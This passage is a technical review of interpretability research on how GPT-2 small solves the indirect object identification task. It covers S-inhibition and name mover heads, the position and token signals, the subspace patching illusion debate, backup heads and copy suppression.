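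Copying from the context to the output is useful well beyond this task, and GPT-2 small has other heads that copy other material. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) applied much the same two tests to "letter mover" heads, which copy capital letters.

### Why copying cannot choose between the names

Suppose that a name mover gives a share *a* of its attention to "Mary" and a share *b* to the two mentions of "John" together, and that it copies both names with the same strength *c*. Ignoring the layer norm and whatever it reads at other positions, it changes the logit difference by

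*c*(*a* − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the head makes a name more likely than a word such as "the" but does not change the logit difference, however well it copies. If *b* is larger, good copying lowers the logit difference.

Adhikari studied a symbolic version of the task with six names. A model with no attention layers gave each name a probability of about one in six, because it had no access to the earlier tokens. Adding one layer with a single head raised the probability of each of the two names in the prompt to about 0.5. The head had learned to copy, since each name raised its own logit, but it attended about equally to both names, so copying could not narrow the choice further. Adhikari argues that a single head cannot both work out which name is right and copy it.

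In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads attend more to the indirect object (IO) than to the repeated name, and neither the word they attend from nor the word they attend to explains this alone. The last token is "to" whichever name is repeated, and "Mary" comes before the repetition, so its position can't contain information about it. In the example with Jerry and Mary, the part of head 9.6 that picks out names gave almost the same value for the right name and the wrong one.

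The preference must therefore come from information that earlier heads bring to END, where it changes the name movers' queries. The S-inhibition heads bring this information. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, the name movers attended to the first mention of the subject and copied the wrong name.

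## S-inhibition heads and their two signals

At END, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 give an average of 0.51 of their attention to S2, the second "John". Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four heads into the name movers' queries at once, using ABC prompts. The name movers then attended more to S1, the first "John", and less to "Mary". The researchers named these four heads "S-inhibition heads" because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to S1.

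S-inhibition heads work mainly by reducing the name movers' attention to the subject, not by directly lowering its logit. Any attention that a name mover withdraws from "John" goes to other tokens, chiefly "Mary". Patching the S-inhibition heads' direct paths to the logits did not have a large effect, as it would have if they mainly lowered the logit of "John". They do seem to have a little direct influence, because after knocking out the name movers, Wang and colleagues found S-inhibition heads among those whose direct paths favoured the right name. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2.

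### Which name and which place

Two kinds of information could help a name mover avoid the first "John". Wang and colleagues call the name itself the token signal and the place where it first occurred the position signal. In an ordinary prompt both signals indicate the same name, so the researchers built sentences in which they conflict. They then used activation patching to insert the four heads' output on an altered sentence into a run on the original.

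"Interpretability in the Wild" uses three alterations: replacing both names with random ones, swapping the first two names, and changing the name at S2 to the other person's. Combining these gives six datasets, including the unaltered one. In the table, the original names are Mary, John, John.

| Names in the sentence that supplies the output | Token signal | Position signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
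|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Random | Original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | Random | Inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

When the two signals conflict, the model's answer follows position. In the third row, the heads carry the right position but the wrong name to avoid, and the output still favors "Mary" by 1.77. In the fourth, the name is right but the position is wrong, and the output favors "John" by 0.99.

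The fitted values come from a formula that Wang and colleagues proposed:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here "position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and "token" is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or inverted. According to the formula, inverting the position signal should lower the logit difference by 4.62 whatever the token signal is. The measured drops are 4.54, 4.41 and 4.93. Inverting the token signal should lower the logit difference by 1.98, and the measured drops are 1.78 and 2.17. The two effects are therefore nearly additive.

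The formula's predictions are too low in all six rows, though, by 0.14 to 0.45. They average zero because the formula has no constant term, while the measurements average 0.28. Adding a constant of 0.28 would cut the average error from 0.28 to 0.10. This constant may reflect a small preference for the right name that affects the answer without passing through these four heads.

### What "position" means

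Wang and colleagues also inserted the heads' output from sentences with longer openings, which moved every name later in the sentence but kept the same distance between the two mentions of the subject, S1 and S2. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal does not encode an absolute position, such as "the fourth token". They expected it to encode mostly the distance between S1 and S2, but did not establish this.

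Kissane and colleagues later found that the distance between S1 and S2 matters little. They worked one step earlier in the circuit, on the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2, where induction heads produce part of the signal. They replaced those outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between S1 and S2. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero keeps none. When they changed only one word, from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

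They concluded that the signal records whether the repeated name's first occurrence came before or after "and". In "Mary and John", the name before "and" is also the first name, so the original experiments could not distinguish between the two explanations. The remaining 43% suggests either that "alongside" partly works like "and" or that the model also represents the order of the names in another way.

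### Low-rank channels between heads

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. On these prompts, the position signal has only two values, so a single direction could carry it, with one sign for each name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such directions in the model's weights. Using singular value decomposition, they split the output-value matrix of each S-inhibition head into 64 components, each of which writes along a single line in the residual stream. They then measured how well each component matches what name mover 9.9 reads, using the composition score from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*:

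score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the matrix that writes, W₂ is the query-key matrix that reads, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The score is high if W₁ writes in directions to which W₂ responds strongly.

The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. It was much clearer for individual components. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average, and each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Merullo and colleagues deleted these components from the weights one at a time. Most deletions reduced the gap between head 9.9's attention to the IO and its attention to S1 by 7% to 14%, but deleting the component in head 7.3 had little effect.

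They also replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction of its dominant component, and varied the vector's length and sign. At one extreme, head 9.9 avoided the first name, and at the other it avoided the second, regardless of which name was correct. The vector came from the weights, so it contained no information about the sentence and acted purely as a position signal. A single number can't easily specify one of a hundred names, so the token signal probably uses other directions.

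The model also seems to use the channel for more than pairs of names. On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads were most active in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. Merullo and colleagues tested the model on prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one, which the model has to supply. They raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86% by setting three inhibition components according to the position of the missing object.

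Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, started at the receiving end. They decomposed each head's query-key matrix, so that the attention score from position *i* to position *j* becomes a sum of 64 terms:

score = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

The vectors uₖ and vₖ are the directions the head reads at the two positions, and σₖ is the weight on that pair. To separate signal from noise, Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. When a head gave more than half of its attention to one token, usually no more than 20 terms remained, and often only two or three. Head 8.6 consistently used about six terms. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used a wide range, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens.

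The filtering makes it possible to trace signals without a contrast prompt. When Franco and Crovella measured how much every earlier head contributed through END to the attention scores of name movers 9.9 and 10.0, many heads had high values and the known connections were not apparent. When they counted only contributions along the directions left after filtering, 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9. They then subtracted individual signals from the residual stream or added extra copies. Subtracting a signal usually lowered the logit difference and adding one raised it, even though these changes typically altered the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1%.

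The full trace agrees only partly with the original circuit. Even after Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, 48% of the heads in their trace were not in the circuit, and the trace missed 31% of the circuit's heads. Some of the added heads may belong in the circuit, such as 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds 8.6. But the method estimates contributions to attention scores, and a head can affect an attention score without much affecting the model's answer.

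Merullo and colleagues picked one or two components per head from the weights alone. Franco and Crovella let the selection depend on the input and found that the selected components varied between inputs. Both approaches assume that a head's singular vectors align with the features it uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers experimental and theoretical support for this assumption when the model represents features as directions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) builds on the tracing method and reports less noisy circuits, with signals that can often be described briefly in plain language.

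### The subspace patching illusion

If one direction carries the position signal, researchers should be able to find it by patching. They run the model on prompt *B* but change its activation along a chosen direction **v** to match prompt *A*:

patched activation = act(*B*) + (p(*A*) − p(*B*)) **v**

Here **v** has length one, and p is the projection of each prompt's activation onto it. If the model then behaves as if the names were in the order of prompt *A*, it is tempting to conclude that **v** represents name order. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this does not follow:

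1. For the patch to work, the activations must differ along **v** between the two prompts, and a change along **v** must be able to affect the output.
2. These two properties can come from unrelated directions. A "disconnected" direction differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it. A "dormant" direction could change the output, but it has nearly the same value on both prompts.
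3. The sum of the two directions has both properties. Patching along it takes a difference from the disconnected direction and uses it to push the activation along the dormant one.
4. The patch can therefore change the answer as intended even though the model does not normally use **v** to carry the feature.

Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals *x*. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would give the same output, but this patch leaves that value unchanged.

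Makelov and colleagues expected MLPs to be especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are disconnected. An MLP between two communicating heads also receives their signal, whether or not it does anything useful with it, so some of the disconnected dimensions will probably vary with the signal.

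They tested this on IOI with the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent, to find one that makes the model act as if the first two names had swapped places. They then did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. As a third candidate, they calculated the residual-stream direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names.

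The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, and how often the wrong name then had the higher logit. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| What the researchers patched at END | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
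| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The direction calculated from the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on a component of it that cannot influence the output by itself. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect is not evidence of anything the MLP has learned. They got these results with names, objects and templates that they had not used in training, which makes overfitting an unlikely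 explanation.

The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. It kept most of its effect without the unreadable part, and its cosine similarity to the direction calculated from attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to it. This is good evidence that the position signal is encoded as a single direction by the end of layer 8, and it shows that DAS can find a real representation if researchers apply it in the right place. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

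### The reply and the state of the dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the test for illusions would also classify good directions as illusions. Their example was the toy network's third hidden value, whose direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

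That figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues' procedure patches the whole line on which the remainder lies, which requires rescaling the remainder to length one. The output is then 5. The rescaled test still fails in the toy network because the network has only one output. The remainder of any direction that can affect that output lies on the same line, so the illusory direction passes too. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and the remainders of different directions can have different effects.

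Wu and colleagues' broader point holds despite the problem with their example. Activations vary along directions that depend on the inputs, and there is no reason to expect those directions to exclude the dimensions that later layers ignore. A real representation can therefore have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agreed that what Makelov and colleagues found in MLPs will be common, but regarded it as a fact about the geometry of representations.

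They also considered the IOI evidence weak. The patch in the MLP made the model prefer the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find anything. They objected to measuring the percentage reduction in the logit difference because it can be large when nothing important changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for instance, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair but hardly applies here, because a 46.7% reduction in the model's usual logit difference is more than 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues noted that three components with effects of that size would reliably change the answer.

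The two groups' measurements agree closely. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the task, it changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% of the time in the MLP. They found that the signal is spread across heads. Patching one direction in any single layer 8 head never changed the answer, and patching the two most important heads, 8.6 and 8.10, together did so less than 20% of the time. Merullo and colleagues did steer head 9.9 through 8.10 alone, but they could make their vector as long as they liked and were measuring attention, while Wu and colleagues inserted values from real prompts and looked for a changed answer.

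Merullo and colleagues also checked their channels against the illusion argument. Patching the inhibition components between similar IOI prompts reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and made the model rank the wrong name above the correct one 35% of the time. Those figures alone cannot rule out an illusion, since the argument is that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their weight edits are more persuasive because deleting a component removes only what the head was already writing. The resulting loss of inhibition therefore suggests that the model was using that component.

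How to interpret the direction in the MLP is still disputed. Makelov and colleagues concede that nobody has a definition of the "true" explanation to judge it against. The MLP could contain two directions that both carry name order and normally cancel out, in which case the patch would separate them and reveal something real. They consider this unlikely because, by the same reasoning, almost any MLP between two communicating heads would contain such a pair, even one with random weights. They also assume that heads and MLPs are the right units for an explanation. In their own toy network, rotating the hidden values makes the illusory direction look like the real one.

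The random-weights result favours Makelov and colleagues on the practical question of whether a successful patch shows where a model represents something. Researchers still use DAS, and the two sides have worked together. Merullo and colleagues cite a 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper that lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author. Geiger also co-wrote *MIB*, in which DAS was better than the other methods tested at locating the variables a model uses.

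## Heads that detect the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" (S2), but they send a signal about the position of the first. According to Wang and colleagues, duplicate-token and induction heads bring information about the first mention to S2.

### Two routes to the second "John"

In the example sentence, "John" is the 4th and 10th token, and "went" is the 5th. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 detect the repetition directly by attending from token 10 to the identical token 4 and copying information from there. Other heads detect it in two steps. First, previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 record at token 5 that the token before it was "John". Then, at token 10, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 match "John" to that record and copy information from token 5.

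If both names repeat, the second step has two possible targets. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in this case, head 2.2's attention depends on which name comes first.

After the second "John", the induction heads would usually predict "went". That prediction doesn't help at END, where the model has to choose between two names. The induction heads matter for this task because their output depends on where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues call such a signal a pointer because it gives the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself.

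### Tests on repeated random tokens

Attention patterns on IOI sentences could reflect the grammar of the templates, so Wang and colleagues also computed three scores for every head on the repeated random sequences they used to test the name movers.

| Score | What it averages | Heads from the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attention to the token just before | 4.11 and 2.2 have the two highest scores |
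| Duplicate-token | Attention to the earlier copy of the current token | 3.0 and 0.1 are in the top three |
| Induction | Attention to the token after that earlier copy | 5.5 and 6.9 are in the top five |

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token. Each head therefore both matches and copies, as the usual definition of an induction head requires.

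Some heads with high scores are not in the circuit. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists six induction heads and ten previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, and the circuit leaves out most of them. An experiment by Kissane and colleagues suggests why one of them, induction head 5.1, is missing. Head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction would predict when only one token matched the earlier text, but over 0.7 when two or more tokens in a row matched. Head 5.5 gave about 0.7 even for a single match. In the example sentence, only one token matches, because "and" precedes the first "John" and a comma precedes the second. In a repeated random sequence, nearly every token has a long match, so the two heads look more alike than they are on this task.

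### The origin of the position signal

The duplicate-token and induction heads both attend to places that depend on the position of S1, so Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were the source of the position signal. To test this, they replaced the heads' output with output from altered sentences. When the alteration changed the position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the alteration changed the repeated name but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% of that drop.

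These heads therefore supply most of the position signal but little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads can probably get the name without them, since the token at S2 is already "John".

The test does not show how the model represents the position. Nanda suggested in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* that the model might label a token as, for example, "the second name in the sentence", since the signal does not depend on absolute position. Kissane and colleagues found that the word "and" matters, which counts against this as a full explanation. They tried six replacements for "and" in the sentences they patched from. The model kept between 29% (with "including") and 68% (with "plus") of its logit difference, although the names stayed in the same order.

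Kissane and colleagues reached the "and" explanation by removing sparse autoencoder features one at a time at S2. Three features in layer 5 mattered most. Two activate when the repeated name first appeared before "and", and one when it first appeared after. Two important features in layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, also activate for names that first appeared before "and". They found one such feature in layer 3, which contains duplicate-token head 3.0. They labeled it as activating when "and" or "or" followed the earlier copy of the name, but in nearly all of the texts they show, the word comes before that copy.

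This pattern fits what each route can detect. The residual stream at the first "John" can contain information about what preceded it but not what followed. In "Mary and John", a duplicate-token head reading from "John" could pick up that "and" came just before. An induction head attends to the token after the first "John", which in "John and Mary" is "and". Copying "and" to S2, as an induction head normally would, might be enough to signal that the repeated name came first. This explanation would need no special mechanism for pointers, but it is based on only six features from whole layers, and one of the layer 5 features does not fully fit it.

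### Heads that act through keys

The three "fuzzy" heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, help mainly through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Wang and colleagues suggested that they amplify the position signal by increasing the attention from END to S2. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect the keys, but in the opposite direction, which partly offsets their contribution to the values.

Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also attends noticeably to the tokens in between. It does not stand out on random tokens. On web text it attends strongly to the current token, and also to the earlier copy if that token is a repeated name. Head 5.8 gives less than 0.1 of its attention to S1+1, though only the first token of the text gets more. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and to tokens before the subject's name.

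A head with a diffuse attention pattern can still be important. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself, which gives a logit difference of about 3.1, and knocked out groups of heads. The table shows the logit difference that remained when they removed every head in a class, and when they kept just one.

| Class | No heads kept | One head kept |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | 1.90 (0.1), 1.66 (0.10), 1.05 (3.0) |
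| Induction | 0.97 | 2.12 (5.5), 1.46 (6.9) |
| Previous-token | 1.31 | 2.28 (4.11), 1.75 (2.2) |

By this measure, fuzzy head 0.10 contributes more than head 3.0. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 were tested differently, in a circuit without the negative name movers. Removing 5.9 lowered the logit difference from 4.07 to 3.33, and removing 5.8 lowered it to 3.83.

The figures also show that the circuit depends on both routes. Removing either the duplicate-token heads or the induction heads reduces the circuit's logit difference by more than half, even with the other class intact. In the full model, the reduction could be smaller because heads outside the circuit might compensate.

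### Evidence from the weights

Wang and colleagues listed several checks that they skipped for lack of time. They did not test whether the query-key matrices of the duplicate-token heads detect a match between two token embeddings, or whether the output-value matrices of these heads copy information about position. They also did not confirm the matching and copying in the weights of the induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had done for small models, or investigate how induction heads produce a position signal.

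A forum post, *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, addresses the second of these gaps. GPT-2 starts each residual stream by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. Suppose that a duplicate-token head in the first layer gives all its attention to copies of the current token *t*, including the current one. What it reads is then approximately

s · (E[t] + Σⱼ wⱼ P[iⱼ])

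Here E and P are the token and position vectors, *i*ⱼ is the position of each copy, *w*ⱼ is the share of attention it receives, and *s* is a scaling factor from the layer norm. The head's output-value matrix then transforms this sum. The token part is the same however the head divides its attention, but the position part depends on where the copies are. If a token occurs at positions 200 and 500, head 0.5 at position 500 attends about equally to both and reads the average of their position vectors. If the token had not occurred before, the head would read only the position vector for 500.

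The post traces this difference to neurons in the first MLP. One of them, neuron 1168, becomes more active the further back the earlier copies are, and copies an average of 100 tokens away raise its activation by about 1.0. The two mentions of John are only six tokens apart, so this neuron is unlikely to matter for IOI. The post also does not establish whether any later component uses it. A follow-up, *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, describes a toy version of a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to measure the distance between two copies. Two attention heads supply the difference between two nearby points on a curve of position vectors, and pairs of neurons convert this difference into a distance and cancel the noise they share. Even if GPT-2 small does this, distance cannot account for most of the IOI signal, because Kissane and colleagues saw little effect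 when they changed the distance.

Evidence on how these heads match tokens is still mostly behavioural. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) tested all 144 heads on sentences that repeat an ordinary word, such as "doctor", and identified 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 as general detectors of repeated tokens. When the earlier token was similar but not identical to the current one, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between their embeddings, head 0.5 gave it 17% as much attention as an exact copy, and head 0.1 gave it 44%. This is roughly how the collision detector that Wang and colleagues proposed should behave, but Balogh did not analyse the query-key weights.

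Balogh also concluded that head 3.0 is not a duplicate-token head, which contradicts the original account. In sequences of 200 tokens, he counted a false positive whenever a token had not occurred before but the head still gave more than 0.1 of its attention from that token to the earlier text. Head 3.0 produced a false positive every time, as did the control heads. But a head's attention must sum to one, so it has to go somewhere even when there is no match. The result therefore does not show that 3.0 fails to attend to a match when there is one, and in Balogh's own sentences it gave repeated words 51 times the baseline attention. He also ranked 3.0 only 50th on a duplicate-token score, which is harder to reconcile with its place in the top three in the original test.

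Other studies support the original label for head 3.0. Kissane and colleagues identified it as a duplicate-token head based on eight of its ten most prominent features. Merullo and colleagues found that two components of its output-value matrix match the S-inhibition heads far better than the rest. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones. When the researchers took a vector from the space the directions span and added it to the residual stream at one of the first two names, they also changed which name the name mover avoided. Using the same method, they did not find a dominant channel from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5.

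Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found both routes in the weights by another method. They split each weight matrix into learned components that read along one direction and write along another, and tied each component to a feature in the model's activations. They then looked for pairs of components that are active on the same text, where one writes along a direction the other reads. Without training on labels from the IOI circuit, they found a duplicate-name component in head 3.0 and an induction component in head 5.5, both of which feed S-inhibition head 8.6. This is good support for the proposed connections, but it does not explain how the output of head 5.5 encodes position.

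These heads probably do more than detect repetition. When Balogh replaced the output of heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 with averages, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. The formula for the first-layer heads suggests a reason. If a token has no earlier copy, such a head attends to the token itself and writes a version of the token's embedding, which later layers may use.

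### The role of the MLPs

Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, perhaps because later heads use its output to identify words. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of head 10.7, treats this output as a token's "effective embedding", the version that later heads read. Replacing it with an average over ABC prompts would make the names harder to identify for every head from layer 1 onward. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 would still detect the repetition, because they act before the first MLP, but the previous-token, induction and name mover heads would receive degraded input. If so, the sign reversal mostly reflects damage to the model's general ability to identify words and is not evidence of a step specific to IOI.

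Removing all eleven later MLPs together brings the logit difference down to −1.1, for reasons that are less clear. Several of them may do overlapping work, so that the model can work without any one of them but not without all. Alternatively, removing eleven at once may distort the residual stream so much that the heads stop working normally. The negative value would fit a model that still copies names but can no longer suppress the repeated one, since it can copy "John" from two positions and "Mary" from only one.

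Later MLPs could also be transforming the position signal on its way from S2 to the S-inhibition heads, which path patching would not reveal.

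## Negative and backup name movers

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked them all out at once to check for other heads that do the same job. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The loss was also small in later measurements. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw no drop, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%.

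When the name movers are removed, two other classes of heads in the circuit provide much of the compensation. The backup name movers contribute more to the right answer, and the negative name movers suppress it less.

### The eight backup heads

To find out which heads had compensated, Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers and repeated their path patching search for heads that act directly on the logits. The heads with the strongest effects had made only a slight positive difference before the knockout. The researchers kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and then looked at how each behaves in the intact model.

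| Heads | What they attend to from END | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mainly the IO, like the name movers | The IO's name |
| 10.2, 11.9 | The IO and S1 about equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | S1 more than the IO | Mainly the subject's name |
| 9.7 | S2 | Apparently the subject's name |

The entry for 9.7 is uncertain. The paper's main text describes the head as copying the subjects of clauses, while the appendix describes it as writing "negatively". Both descriptions could be right if "negatively" refers to the logit difference, which falls when a head copies "John".

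The label "backup name mover" therefore covers heads that behave rather differently in the intact model. Wang and colleagues found that the exact choice of backup heads did not change the circuit's behaviour much, and that these heads were individually the least important for the task.

The layer order creates a further problem for the "backup" label. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 share a layer with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so their output at END is the same whether or not the name movers are knocked out. If their measured effect grew after the knockout, the later MLPs or the final layer norm must have processed the same output differently. The four backup heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

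### Redundancy, backup and weakened opposition

A model can still answer correctly after losing a head, for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and only one other head affects that difference.

| The other head | Its contribution before the loss | Its contribution after the loss | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
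| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A redundant head does the same work whether or not the name mover is present. It keeps the answer right, but removing the name mover still causes the full drop of 3. With a backup head, the drop is only 2 because the backup starts contributing after the removal. The drop is also 2 with a negative head, which doesn't support the right answer but stops working against it once the name mover is gone. Researchers call the last two cases "self-repair", meaning that later components change in a way that offsets the loss.

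The eight backup heads are partly redundant and partly backup. Gong and colleagues found that the heads' direct contributions totaled +0.57 in the intact model and +1.68 after removing the name movers. The total rose gradually as they removed more name movers. To test whether this increase matters, they removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than removing the name movers alone.

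They also searched for backups without using the published list, ranking heads by how much more their removal matters once the name movers are gone. Holding the top eight heads in this ranking at their normal outputs caused a drop of 0.90. The eight heads that Wang and colleagues chose are therefore probably not the eight that compensate most for the missing name movers.

### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the outputs of negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 and measured a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. This describes how the heads behave on names but does not explain why a model would have them.

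In *Copy Suppression*, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and three colleagues proposed a general rule for head 10.7 that applies to any text:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence, so the negative name mover head lowers its logit. Suppressing repeated words hurts the prediction here only because "Mary" is the correct answer.

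McDougall and colleagues tested steps 2 and 3 on the model's weights. For the output side, they took each token in the vocabulary and calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to that token alone. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

To test the head's attention, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to stand for a confident prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys of all the tokens in the vocabulary. In 95.72% of cases the best match was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a head that attends to copies of the current token might also pass this test. The researchers therefore repeated it with the vector that later heads use to recognise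 the current token. The match was much weaker, which suggests that head 10.7 responds to predictions.

They then asked how much of the head's effect on ordinary text the rule explains. They kept only what 10.7 reads from the 5% of context tokens that the model is already predicting most strongly, and from that only the part that lowers each token's own logit. They compared this stripped-down head with full removal:

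share explained = 1 − *D*(stripped down) / *D*(removed)

*D* is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. On OpenWebText, a replica of GPT-2's training text, the share was 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure is good evidence of what the head does but weaker evidence of when it does it, because the stripped-down head still uses the real attention weights. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only the predictions in the residual stream, the share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The result also depends on the metric, since the stripped-down head preserved 82% of the average effect on the model's loss but only 45% of the absolute change in loss measured token by token. The same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which makes 76.9% less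 distinctive.

For the IOI task, the link between the negative heads and the name movers is well supported. McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with values from ABC prompts. The heads' extra attention to the IO over S1 dropped to 0.08 for 10.7 and to almost nothing for 11.10. Removing the name movers therefore removes the signal that leads the negative heads to suppress "Mary".

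This may also explain why the effect of head 10.7 on the logit difference turned *positive* after the knockout in the original paper, when a head with nothing to suppress should contribute about zero. If the head now attends about equally to each occurrence of a name, it attends to "John" twice and "Mary" once, and so lowers the logit for "John" more.

### Dividing up the repair

To measure each head's part in the compensation, McDougall and colleagues recorded its direct contribution to the logit difference before (*x*) and after (*y*) they ablated the name movers. The share of head *c* is

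(*y*_c − *x*_c) / Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*)

where the sum runs over all the later heads. Suppose that a negative head goes from −2 to −1 and a backup head from 0 to 1.5. The total change is 2.5, and the negative head's share is 1/2.5, or 40%. Now add a third head that falls from 0.5 to 0. The total shrinks to 2 and the negative head's share rises to 50%, although it has done nothing different. These are shares of a net change, so they depend on how much other heads got worse.

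Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. Most of the remainder must come from heads that work differently. McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that when a name mover copies a name, negative heads attend more to that name and backup heads attend less. Removing the name mover therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes raise the logit difference.

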